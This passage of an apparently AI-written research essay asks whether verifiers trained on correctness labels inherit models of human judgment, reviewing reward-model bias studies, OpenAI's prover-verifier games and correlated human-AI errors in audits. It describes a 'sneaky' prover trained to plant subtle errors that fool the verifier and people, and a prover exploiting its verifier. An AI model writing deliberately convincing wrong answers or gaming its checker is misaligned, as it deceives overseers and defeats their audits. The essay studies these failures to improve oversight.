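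I think familiarity is a stronger candidate. Some false SciQ statements replace a term in a true sentence, producing phrases such as "protective energy from a warm cola". A scorer could reject these because they are unlike anything in its pretraining text. The word counter had no access to that text, so it couldn't detect this kind of familiarity.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, give a reason why left-leaning statements might be more familiar. They sampled documents from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, and classified them with language models. About 4.5% leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. In validation, the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true imbalance may be larger. If common phrasing helps a scorer recognize true statements, and left-leaning phrasing is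 more common, the scorer would favour left-leaning statements without representing anyone's opinion. Comparing each statement's score with its probability under the original Pythia model would test this directly.

The scorers might instead have inherited political opinions from Pythia, but the evidence on base models' opinions is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that base models lean further right than fine-tuned ones. If that holds for Pythia, the truth scorers did not simply copy its opinions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) places base models near the political centre and finds that instruction tuning moves them left. Ceron and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those that models express across eight policy issues, and say this correlation is already present in most base models. These studies used different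 questions and models, and none measured Pythia's preferences on Fulay and colleagues' statements.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that political bias grows with model size, while *Only a Little to the Left* finds that size has little effect among open instruction-tuned models. In the truth experiment, training updated all the weights of the smallest model but only small added matrices in the two larger ones, so size was not the only difference between them.

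Another explanation is that networks already associate truth with a political side. The journalist Sandrine Ceurstemont raises this possibility in *Identifying Political Bias in AI* (Communications of the ACM), along with the possibility that no dataset is fully objective. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) offer some relevant evidence from instruction-tuned models. They trained truth classifiers on the activations for uncontroversial statements, then applied them to disputed claims while the model answered as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The classifiers' ratings of truth shifted toward the persona's politics.

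This is a larger dependence on viewpoint than Sturgeon and colleagues found with historical personas, perhaps because the training text doesn't settle current political disputes. So a truth score for a disputed claim may partly reflect the viewpoint from which the network reads it. But when Kozlowski and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B no persona, they found almost no correlation (0.02) in the model between how liberal a word was and how good it was. That counts against a fixed link between liberal and good, although there could still be one between liberal and true.

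Fulay and colleagues found that training on truth labels produced a left-leaning bias in scorers built from Pythia. A different starting model might have produced a smaller lean or the opposite one, so *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) overstates the result when it cites them as observing that truthfulness training itself induces the bias.

Each scorer's training was also very short, with a single pass over its dataset in batches of 128. If each machine-written statement appeared in only one pair, training on that set took about a dozen steps. So the experiment shows that a scorer can have strong preferences on subjects its labels never covered, but it provides little evidence about what survives training on hundreds of thousands of solutions.

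### The same labels on different starting models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues directly compared starting models by studying ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 models. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked possible one-word answers by score.

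A dictionary built by psychologists identified words for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual achievement, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were responding to the question's meaning as well as to the words.

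The size of the difference, as Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar r_1-\bar r_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

For bell-shaped distributions, a $d$ of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is moderate, and the two groups overlap a lot.

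The public reward models differ in their training data as well as their starting models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that much data, a reward model built on Qwen remained distinct from both others.

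The gap was also striking in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers kept the language head, the output layer that predicts the next token, and added a loss term to preserve the models' ability to generate text. This may be why the gap lasted, but nobody has isolated its effect. If it is the reason, the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues would be at similar risk, since they also kept predicting text.

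Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the language models themselves assigned to agency and communion words, both in the instruction-tuned models and in their pretrained versions, so instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. The political experiment did not trace its result back to the pretrained models in this way.

The study is therefore strong evidence that scorers inherit preferences from their starting models, but it doesn't test training on correctness alone. Its labels recorded human preferences, and its controlled runs began with instruction-tuned models. Its figure of 100,000 pairs also isn't a reliable general threshold for verifiers, because preference data rarely settle whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, while an answer key gives the correct answer to every arithmetic problem in the training set. Correctness labels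 could quickly remove inherited differences on such problems but leave them in place on unfamiliar ones, which would fit the theory of feature reuse.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design that could separate the influence of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction dataset, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning that psychologists have documented in people.

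The resulting models clustered more by pretrained model than by fine-tuning dataset. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Both values are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

One of these biases, *belief bias*, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its reasoning is valid. A verifier with this bias would pass a bad proof of a true statement. On one measure, both pretrained models scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most T5-based models still had positive scores and most OLMo-based models still had negative ones.

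A starting model can therefore influence later verdicts in ways that would not show up in tests of its own behaviour. But the two models also differ in architecture, so this influence may not come from their pretraining text. The equivalent experiment on verifiers would replace the instruction datasets with two sets of correctness labels.

### Inherited bias without a model of evaluators

Even a clear result from that experiment would only partly answer the main question. An *inherited bias* is any tendency in the scores that comes from the starting weights. A model of evaluators is more specific, because it contains information about which solutions people would accept. A reward model can rank "freedom" above "love", and a truth scorer can favour familiar phrasing, without either one predicting people's judgments.

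A political lean learned from human writing might count as a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, but it would be poor evidence that a verifier can predict how a person will mark a particular solution.

An inherited bias and a model of evaluators can produce the same mistakes, so the errors a verifier shares with people can't be used to tell the two apart. Suppose a verifier, like people, accepts weak arguments for believable conclusions. It may have learned that believable conclusions usually come with good arguments, or it may be estimating what people accept.

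Some of TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, such as the idea that standing like a powerful person makes you feel powerful. Labeling these answers false penalizes a scorer that predicts popular belief. But a scorer could match the labels by predicting what well-informed people accept, by using its knowledge of the facts, or by recognizing the cautious tone of the true answers. Its later preference for left-leaning statements is compatible with all three.

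A better test is to vary what the verifier is told about the marker. If the same solution comes with a note describing the marker as a beginner or a specialist, a verifier that models the marker might change its score, while one with only a fixed preference for certain phrasing should not. Even if the score changes, the note might simply have altered how the network reads the solution. The verifier could also model an average marker, in which case the score might not change.

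### Why plausible mistakes are harder to catch

People find a plausible wrong answer harder to reject than an absurd one. A network that shows the same pattern may seem to model human judgment. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured the pattern in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model prompted to check answers to trivia questions.

For 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers that differed in how believable they were. The model judged each one, along with the answer it had given itself. The table shows how often it accepted wrong answers, and its sensitivity,

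$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers accepted, $F$ is the share of wrong answers accepted, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. A value of zero means the model can't tell right from wrong.

| Wrong answer | Accepted as correct | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 |
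| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| From an unrelated field | 2% | 5.08 |

The model accepted at least 97% of correct answers throughout, so it wasn't becoming stricter in general. It accepted its own mistakes at a high rate partly because they came from questions where its knowledge was weak, whereas GPT-4o's wrong answers also covered questions the model could answer.

Kumaran and colleagues explain error detection by comparing it to human memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a network may produce a wrong answer and, after finishing it, detect that it fits the question badly. They found such a signal at the line break just after the answer. Because the network processes text in order, the signal forms before the network reads the request to check the answer.

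A probe at that point predicted the later verdict almost perfectly. When the researchers scrambled the answer's representation, error detection nearly disappeared. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity, so the signal can affect the verdict.

This account explains the effect of plausibility without any model of people. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" is an Australian city that often appears in text about the country, so it fits the question much better than "oxygen" does. A person may find "Sydney" tempting for the same reason. Both the network and the person have learned which things go together, and the network doesn't need to predict the person's judgment.

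The experiment doesn't measure how closely the model's mistakes match people's, because GPT-4o decided which answers were plausible and no human participants judged them. The model also hadn't been trained as a verifier on correctness labels for this test. The results show only that sensitivity to plausibility is weak evidence for a model of evaluators.

Arithmetic may involve even simpler checks. Kumaran and colleagues describe work by Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that small language models detect arithmetic errors with components that match digits on the surface. These checks run before later layers finish computing the answer. A solution that repeats the same wrong number consistently might pass such a check, and it might also fool a person who is skimming, because both checks are shallow.

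To test whether a verifier uses a model of human judgment or only tracks plausibility, researchers need wrong solutions that fit their problems equally well but differ in how often people accept them. They could use the base model's probability for each solution to roughly control for fit, and measure acceptance rates in experiments where people check the solutions. If the verifier's scores still followed those rates, and changed when the information that predicts the rates was erased from the verifier, there would be a much stronger case that it uses a model of human judgment.

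## What a prover learns when it is trained against such a verifier

A prover trained against a verifier learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, so those solutions can be evidence of how the verifier scores them. If the scores depend on a model of human judgment from pretraining, the prover should drift toward solutions that people also find convincing. In the main experiment of this kind, training against a small verifier affected how well people could check the solutions, but a model of human judgment in the verifier is only one of at least three plausible explanations.

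### How the game works

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its game on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. Both players are neural networks. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the correct answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

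The goal is a complete and sound way of checking answers. *Completeness* means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the correct answer is "yes". *Soundness* means that no prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no".

What the prover learns depends heavily on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to what its messages reveal, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it needs a rule that still works against the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues proved that in this case the game's equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which checking is complete and sound.

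They tried the game on toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates. When there was no blue plus, it sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. Even then, 99% of its "yes" answers were right, compared with none for a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover.

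### Grade-school mathematics with a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI moved the game to written solutions of problems like those in GSM8K. A prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. Completeness now means that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Neither is fully achievable with language models, so the researchers looked for progress on both.

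The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models had received a little training on human-written derivations but no extensive post-training. They therefore meet the earlier standard for starting models fairly well, although ChatGPT wrote 100,000 of the training problems.

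Each round begins by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer is right. Its loss is the pairwise loss used for the truth-trained scorers, applied to a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, plus a term $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(x,y)^2\big]$ that keeps the raw scores near zero. Without that term, adding the same amount to every score on a problem would leave the loss unchanged.

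Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning. For each problem and role it writes a batch of solutions. If $z'$ is a solution's score minus the batch average, the reward in the main experiment is

$$R=\begin{cases}\;\;\,z' & \text{if } z'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -z' & \text{if } z'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } z'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. Every solution with a below-average score gets the same penalty, so fitting the role affects the prover's reward only if the solution is convincing enough to score at least average.

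Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized the prover's assigned role, helpful or sneaky. The two kinds of prover quickly developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart. The researchers suspected that a verifier trained on such solutions would learn to recognize the style instead of the errors. Under the main reward, the same kind of classifier had close to chance accuracy by the last round.

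At the start of each new round, the prover and verifier return to their initial weights. The only change is that the verifier's training data now include solutions from earlier provers. A trick that fooled one verifier therefore appears in the next verifier's training data, labeled "incorrect".

To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from several provers. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

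For comparison, the researchers trained a prover with a reward for correct final answers alone. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Contractors took longer to judge them and were less accurate, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions.

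Newer work on reasoning models broadly agrees. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that several models trained on outcomes mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then return to coherent prose for the final response. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* supports the claim in its title with experiments on Qwen2.5 models. Rewarding only correct answers evidently does little to keep a model's reasoning readable.

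The helpful prover in the game did better on legibility. After the last round, contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the initial model, even though the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with correctness-only training, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round, which suggests that the early rounds made solutions less legible and later ones restored their legibility.

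The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, using three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

The game itself worked only for some sizes of verifier:

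| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, inaccurate and poorly legible solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training went much as described above |
| Equal | Accurate but poorly legible solutions, and a verifier that did not become more robust |

Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the failures at either end. They also suspected that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check anything, and that a prover as large as its verifier may easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

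The sneaky prover's errors became harder to see over the rounds of training. When GPT-4 rated short portions of its solutions, the lowest rating stayed low but the average rose. One solution from round 3 divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon and gets 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875. The customers therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and the rest of the reasoning is coherent.

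Contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. This would be the most direct evidence that the verifier and people make the same mistakes, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that it comes from a flawed pilot. Only ten contractors took part, with a minute per solution. They also saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. The evidence that what fools the verifier also fools people is therefore much weaker than the evidence that training against the verifier helps people check the helpful prover's solutions.

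### Did the verifier read like a person?

One explanation is that the verifier learned to read like a human from its pretraining text, so the prover was in effect training against a stand-in for a human reader.

Some of the solutions that fooled the verifier make it hard to believe that it had a good model of what people accept. In a high-scoring solution from round 1, the prover discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about pressure from the seller's relatives instead of working out how many glasses of lemonade were left. In another from round 3, the prover treated November as having 11 days. Most people would reject both solutions within 45 seconds, so a verifier that predicted people's verdicts well should have rejected them too.

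These are selected examples, and the sneaky prover was searching for places where the verifier fails, so it could have found flaws in a model of human judgment that worked well on ordinary solutions. Still, the examples suggest that any such model was either rough or had limited influence on the verifier's score.

The results on verifier size are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. A larger language model should predict people better, yet the verifier as large as the prover led to poorly legible solutions. Perhaps it relied less on predicted acceptance because it could check more for itself, as in the earlier two-signal example. In that case, legibility should be best with a verifier large enough to have a useful model of readers but too weak to judge solutions without it. The observed range of sizes is compatible with this, but we would also expect it if the verifier only needed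 some minimum ability to check arithmetic.

It is hard to say how the influence of an inherited human model would change from one round to the next. The verifier restarted from the same weights each round, so any such model started out the same, but the mix of wrong solutions in the training data changed. People would reject the lemonade essay, so labelling it "incorrect" makes predicted human acceptance a better guide to correctness. Labelling the paint solution "incorrect" makes it a worse guide if people tend to accept that solution. Early rounds might therefore have strengthened the verifier's use of a human model and later ones weakened it. Contractors' accuracy rose over the rounds, so a verifier that simply imitated human approval is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

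### Did the prover just stay close to human writing?

The prover might have stayed legible because it started that way. Besides its training on human-written derivations, its reward included a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

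where $\pi$ is the prover and $\pi_0$ the initial model. It grows when the prover writes solutions that the initial model would have been unlikely to write.

The prover's instructions probably helped too. They were to explain each solution in a way that would maximize the user's understanding and, in the sneaky role, to include a subtle flaw in an otherwise coherent explanation. These instructions favored writing for human readers whatever the verifier was like, and the prover could draw on its own model of those readers from pretraining.

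However, the correctness-only prover had the same starting point and the same penalty, and its solutions still became unintelligible. So did those of a prover trained against the very small verifier. When asked how old someone's father was, it wrote sentence after sentence about introducing useful concepts and notations, then gave the answer in dollars. The penalty alone was too weak to keep a prover's solutions legible.

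The improvement between rounds is also hard to explain this way. Every round started from the same prover and used the same penalty and instructions. Later rounds generally ran longer, because the sneaky prover needed more steps to fool the verifier, and longer training should make a prover's writing less like a human's. If contractors nevertheless judged the later solutions more accurately, the likely cause is the verifier's new training data.

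Much of the helpful prover's final legibility could still come from its human-like starting point. It gained less accuracy than the correctness-only prover, so it may have changed less during training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Comparing the two provers at equal accuracy would give a better estimate of how much legibility training against the verifier preserved.

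They also repeated the game with models that had not received the extra training on mathematics, and reported that training went much the same way. That makes the human-written derivations look less important. But those models had still learned from human text, and the comparison did not measure how well people could check the solutions.

### Do all limited checkers need the same help?

The remaining explanation doesn't require the verifier to have a model of human judgment. People in a hurry and small networks both have limited capacity to check a solution, so the same things may help both, such as short steps and stated intermediate results. They may also miss the same errors, such as the bad division in the paint problem.

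In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when small checks help a person who can put in only limited effort. In their model, the human verifier becomes less reliable as a check gets more demanding, and more reliable with effort and expertise. In one example, which assumes how difficult each task is, five small randomized checks of a matrix multiplication meet the chosen error limits, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not.

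Splitting a solution into more steps gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a reader judges one long step of a correct solution properly 80% of the time. If five shorter steps replace it, and the reader judges each properly 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging all five properly is $0.97^5$, or about 86%. At 95% per step, it would be about 77%, which is lower than for the single long step. Shorter steps therefore help only if each one is much easier to check. This applies to almost any limited checker, human or not.

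Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found signs that different small models need similar help. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of reasoning from 12 strong models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Two weak models from different companies produced very similar rankings of the 12 (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning from the more accurate strong models tended to be slightly less useful, with a correlation of −0.39. But both weak models had learned from human text, so their agreement might come from shared limits or shared reading habits.

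Vision research provides an older case without language pretraining. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) altered images to fool several vision networks and found that the changes also influenced people who saw the images only briefly. However, the paper had adapted the networks to imitate the early stages of human vision, so the shared errors did not arise from limited capacity alone.

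Limited checkers might need clearer prose, or they might need information that exposes the error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, help to separate these possibilities. They asked how well a model's written justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their measure first records whether a rater judges the bare answer correctly, then whether the rater judges it correctly with the justification:

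$$v_{\text{bal}}=\frac14\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\;\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}P(\text{correct verdict with justification}\mid G=g,\;B=b)$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the answer is right, and $B$ is 1 if the rater's verdict on the bare answer was correct. All four combinations count equally, so a rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5.

Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language did not reliably help. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the measure for all three models, by up to 0.08. Another method compared the solution with several alternatives and rewrote it to mention where they disagreed. This raised the measure by 0.03 to 0.08 for every model, mostly because raters caught more wrong answers.

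This result counts against the idea that solutions are easy to check because their style is human-like. It fits the limited-checker explanation better, provided that training against the verifier leads the helpful prover to show more of its working and not just to write more smoothly. The evidence is limited, though, because the raters were language models, and Zhu and colleagues compared them with only 19 students, whose agreement with the models was moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

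The same study gives a reason to doubt that training against a model of human approval would have produced checkable solutions. As developers tuned two open models, accuracy rose substantially but the measure hardly improved. In one of them, tuning on preferences made GSM8K errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers that raters had initially accepted, the share they rejected after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%. A prover trained against a model of approval might similarly learn to make its mistakes convincing. Training for correctness does not remove this danger. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers that score individual steps can reward fluent but wrong reasoning.

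### A more robust verifier without clearer solutions

One variant of the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues might seem to count against both a human-like verifier and shared limits. The prover had no assigned role, and its reward was the verifier's score. As before, each round's solutions were added to the next verifier's training data. Over the rounds, the verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but contractors' accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly.

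Each round of this variant normally continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's training solutions were correct, and the contractors judged solutions from the end of the round. By then the prover had learned to exploit the verifier, so it was closer to a sneaky prover than a helpful one. People's accuracy might well fall as such a prover's mistakes became subtler, even if the verifier reads solutions like a person or simply needs what people need to check them. In either case, one might otherwise expect a better verifier to lead to solutions that people can check more easily. An unchanged average could also hide opposite effects that cancel out.

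The human data for this variant come from the same flawed pilot, which used ten contractors and a fixed order and was small enough that it could easily have missed a real change. At most, the result suggests that a robust verifier is not enough to make solutions legible. The helpful role may matter too, because a prover in that role earns reward for being convincing only when it is also correct.

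### The missing control

A better test would replace the pretrained verifier with one that was not pretrained on human text, and keep the prover, its instructions and its penalty the same. If the solutions were still as easy for people to check, the verifier would not need an inherited model of human judgment to make them so. If the new verifier became just as robust but the solutions became harder for people to follow, the case that the original verifier inherited such a model would be much stronger. OpenAI's experiment did not include this control.

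A verifier without pretraining is awkward to build. Even if it started from random weights and trained only on labelled solutions, it would still learn from sentences written by a pretrained prover. It might also be too weak, like the smallest verifier in the main experiment, and then poor legibility would be little evidence that pretraining matters. Writing the problems and solutions in an artificial notation would avoid some of these difficulties, and using a hand-written program to check each step would avoid more.

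Anil and colleagues trained their verifiers without any human text, but nobody tested whether people could use the provers' messages. A person could presumably use a message that gives the coordinates of a plus sign. For other tasks, the two networks might develop a code that no person could read. Anil and colleagues suggested choosing verifiers "aligned with human perception" to get interpretable proofs, which implies that they did not expect every checkable proof to be readable.

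A chess study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, comes closer to testing people. The researchers extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess. They discarded the 97.6% that did not help a less trained version of the network choose better moves, then removed those that did not seem new to human play. Four grandmasters studied examples of the remaining ideas and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

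So a student network trained without human games can select ideas that people can learn. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that passed the filter, so the study can't show whether the filter made the ideas easier for them. Learning a strategy also differs from spotting an error, and grandmasters are far from typical readers.

A newer version of the prover-verifier game would make the control easier to run. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains a solver for correctness, then freezes it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier, either in a faithful role, where it must keep the solver's answer, or in a sneaky role, where it argues for a wrong one.

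The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. Its text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test the text on people. Their main verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and a preliminary attempt with 0.5 billion produced little visible improvement. The smaller verifier might have had a worse model of readers or just been worse at arithmetic. The translator also started from a chat model, which had already been trained to write for people.

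Even so, the design removes one difficulty in interpreting the OpenAI results, where legibility and accuracy changed together. Researchers could keep the solver's answers fixed and train two copies of the same translator, one against a pretrained verifier and the other against a verifier never trained on human text. They could then ask people to check both sets of translations under the same time limit.

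## Which dangers of human models apply to a verifier

If that experiment showed that a verifier had inherited a human model, researchers would still need to know what harm the model could do. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about general AI systems that design things and act in the world, whereas a verifier only reads a solution and outputs a score. Some of the dangers they listed arise as soon as a network stores a human model, some arise only if the model affects the scores, and others arise only if the system chooses actions.

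### Independent audits

Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its engineers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from made-up cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that how far we can trust a good-looking design depends a lot on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it doesn't, the design is probably good, because the system had no other way to make it look good. If it does, the design may be partly fitted to the reviewers, who can't detect this because their own judgment is the only test they have. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. Exam scores reflect what students know if they studied the subject, but if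 they studied past exams, the scores reflect their skill at exams and reveal less about their knowledge of the subject the higher they go.

For a verifier, the audit is a person checking solutions that the verifier has accepted. Suppose each of them misses 10% of wrong solutions. If $p$ is this miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share of wrong solutions that both miss is

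$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the verifier and a person each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, the share of errors that both miss is 1%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the share is $0.1^2+0.5(0.1)(0.9)$, or 5.5%. The person catches 90% of the verifier's misses in the first case and 45% in the second.

The difference matters more once a prover trains against the verifier. Suppose the prover has learned to write wrong solutions that always pass the verifier and resemble those it ordinarily misses. Out of 1,000 such solutions, 100 would get past the person if the person's misses were independent of the verifier's, and 550 would if the two were correlated at 0.5.

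Independent mistakes also cause more correct solutions to be rejected when a solution needs approval from both the person and the verifier. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions, together they reject 19% when their mistakes are independent and 14.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

Avoiding human models doesn't fully protect the audit. When engineers find a flawed design in testing, they change the system and test again, which over many rounds tends to select for a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more often. Developers who keep revising a verifier until it passes human spot checks would apply the same selection pressure as the engineers.

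### How often people and models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but measured values for general-purpose models are not far below it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, many of them about oversight tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In the example above, those correlations would give joint miss rates of 4.7% and 6.4%. A person is therefore a better auditor of a model than a second model is, but human errors are still far from independent of the model's, since the groups were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet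 got wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer from a few people was correct on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, compared with about 16% if their errors had been independent.

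Neither study tested verifiers trained on correctness, and both pooled easy and hard questions, which is enough to produce a correlation. Suppose 2 in 11 wrong solutions are hard to catch, and the verifier and the person each independently miss 55% of these and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of all wrong solutions, and they both miss the same 5.5%. Their misses therefore have a correlation of 0.5, although neither needs a model of the other.

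Software engineers ran into this problem when some hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-launch program without communicating, and their programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

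*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The programs do geometry and contain no model of anyone, although the agents that wrote them had learned from human text and code. Voting still helped a lot, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three.

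Adding more AI checkers is a weak substitute for an independent one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel of $k$ correlated judges is worth, and the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, a verifier and a person whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent judges.

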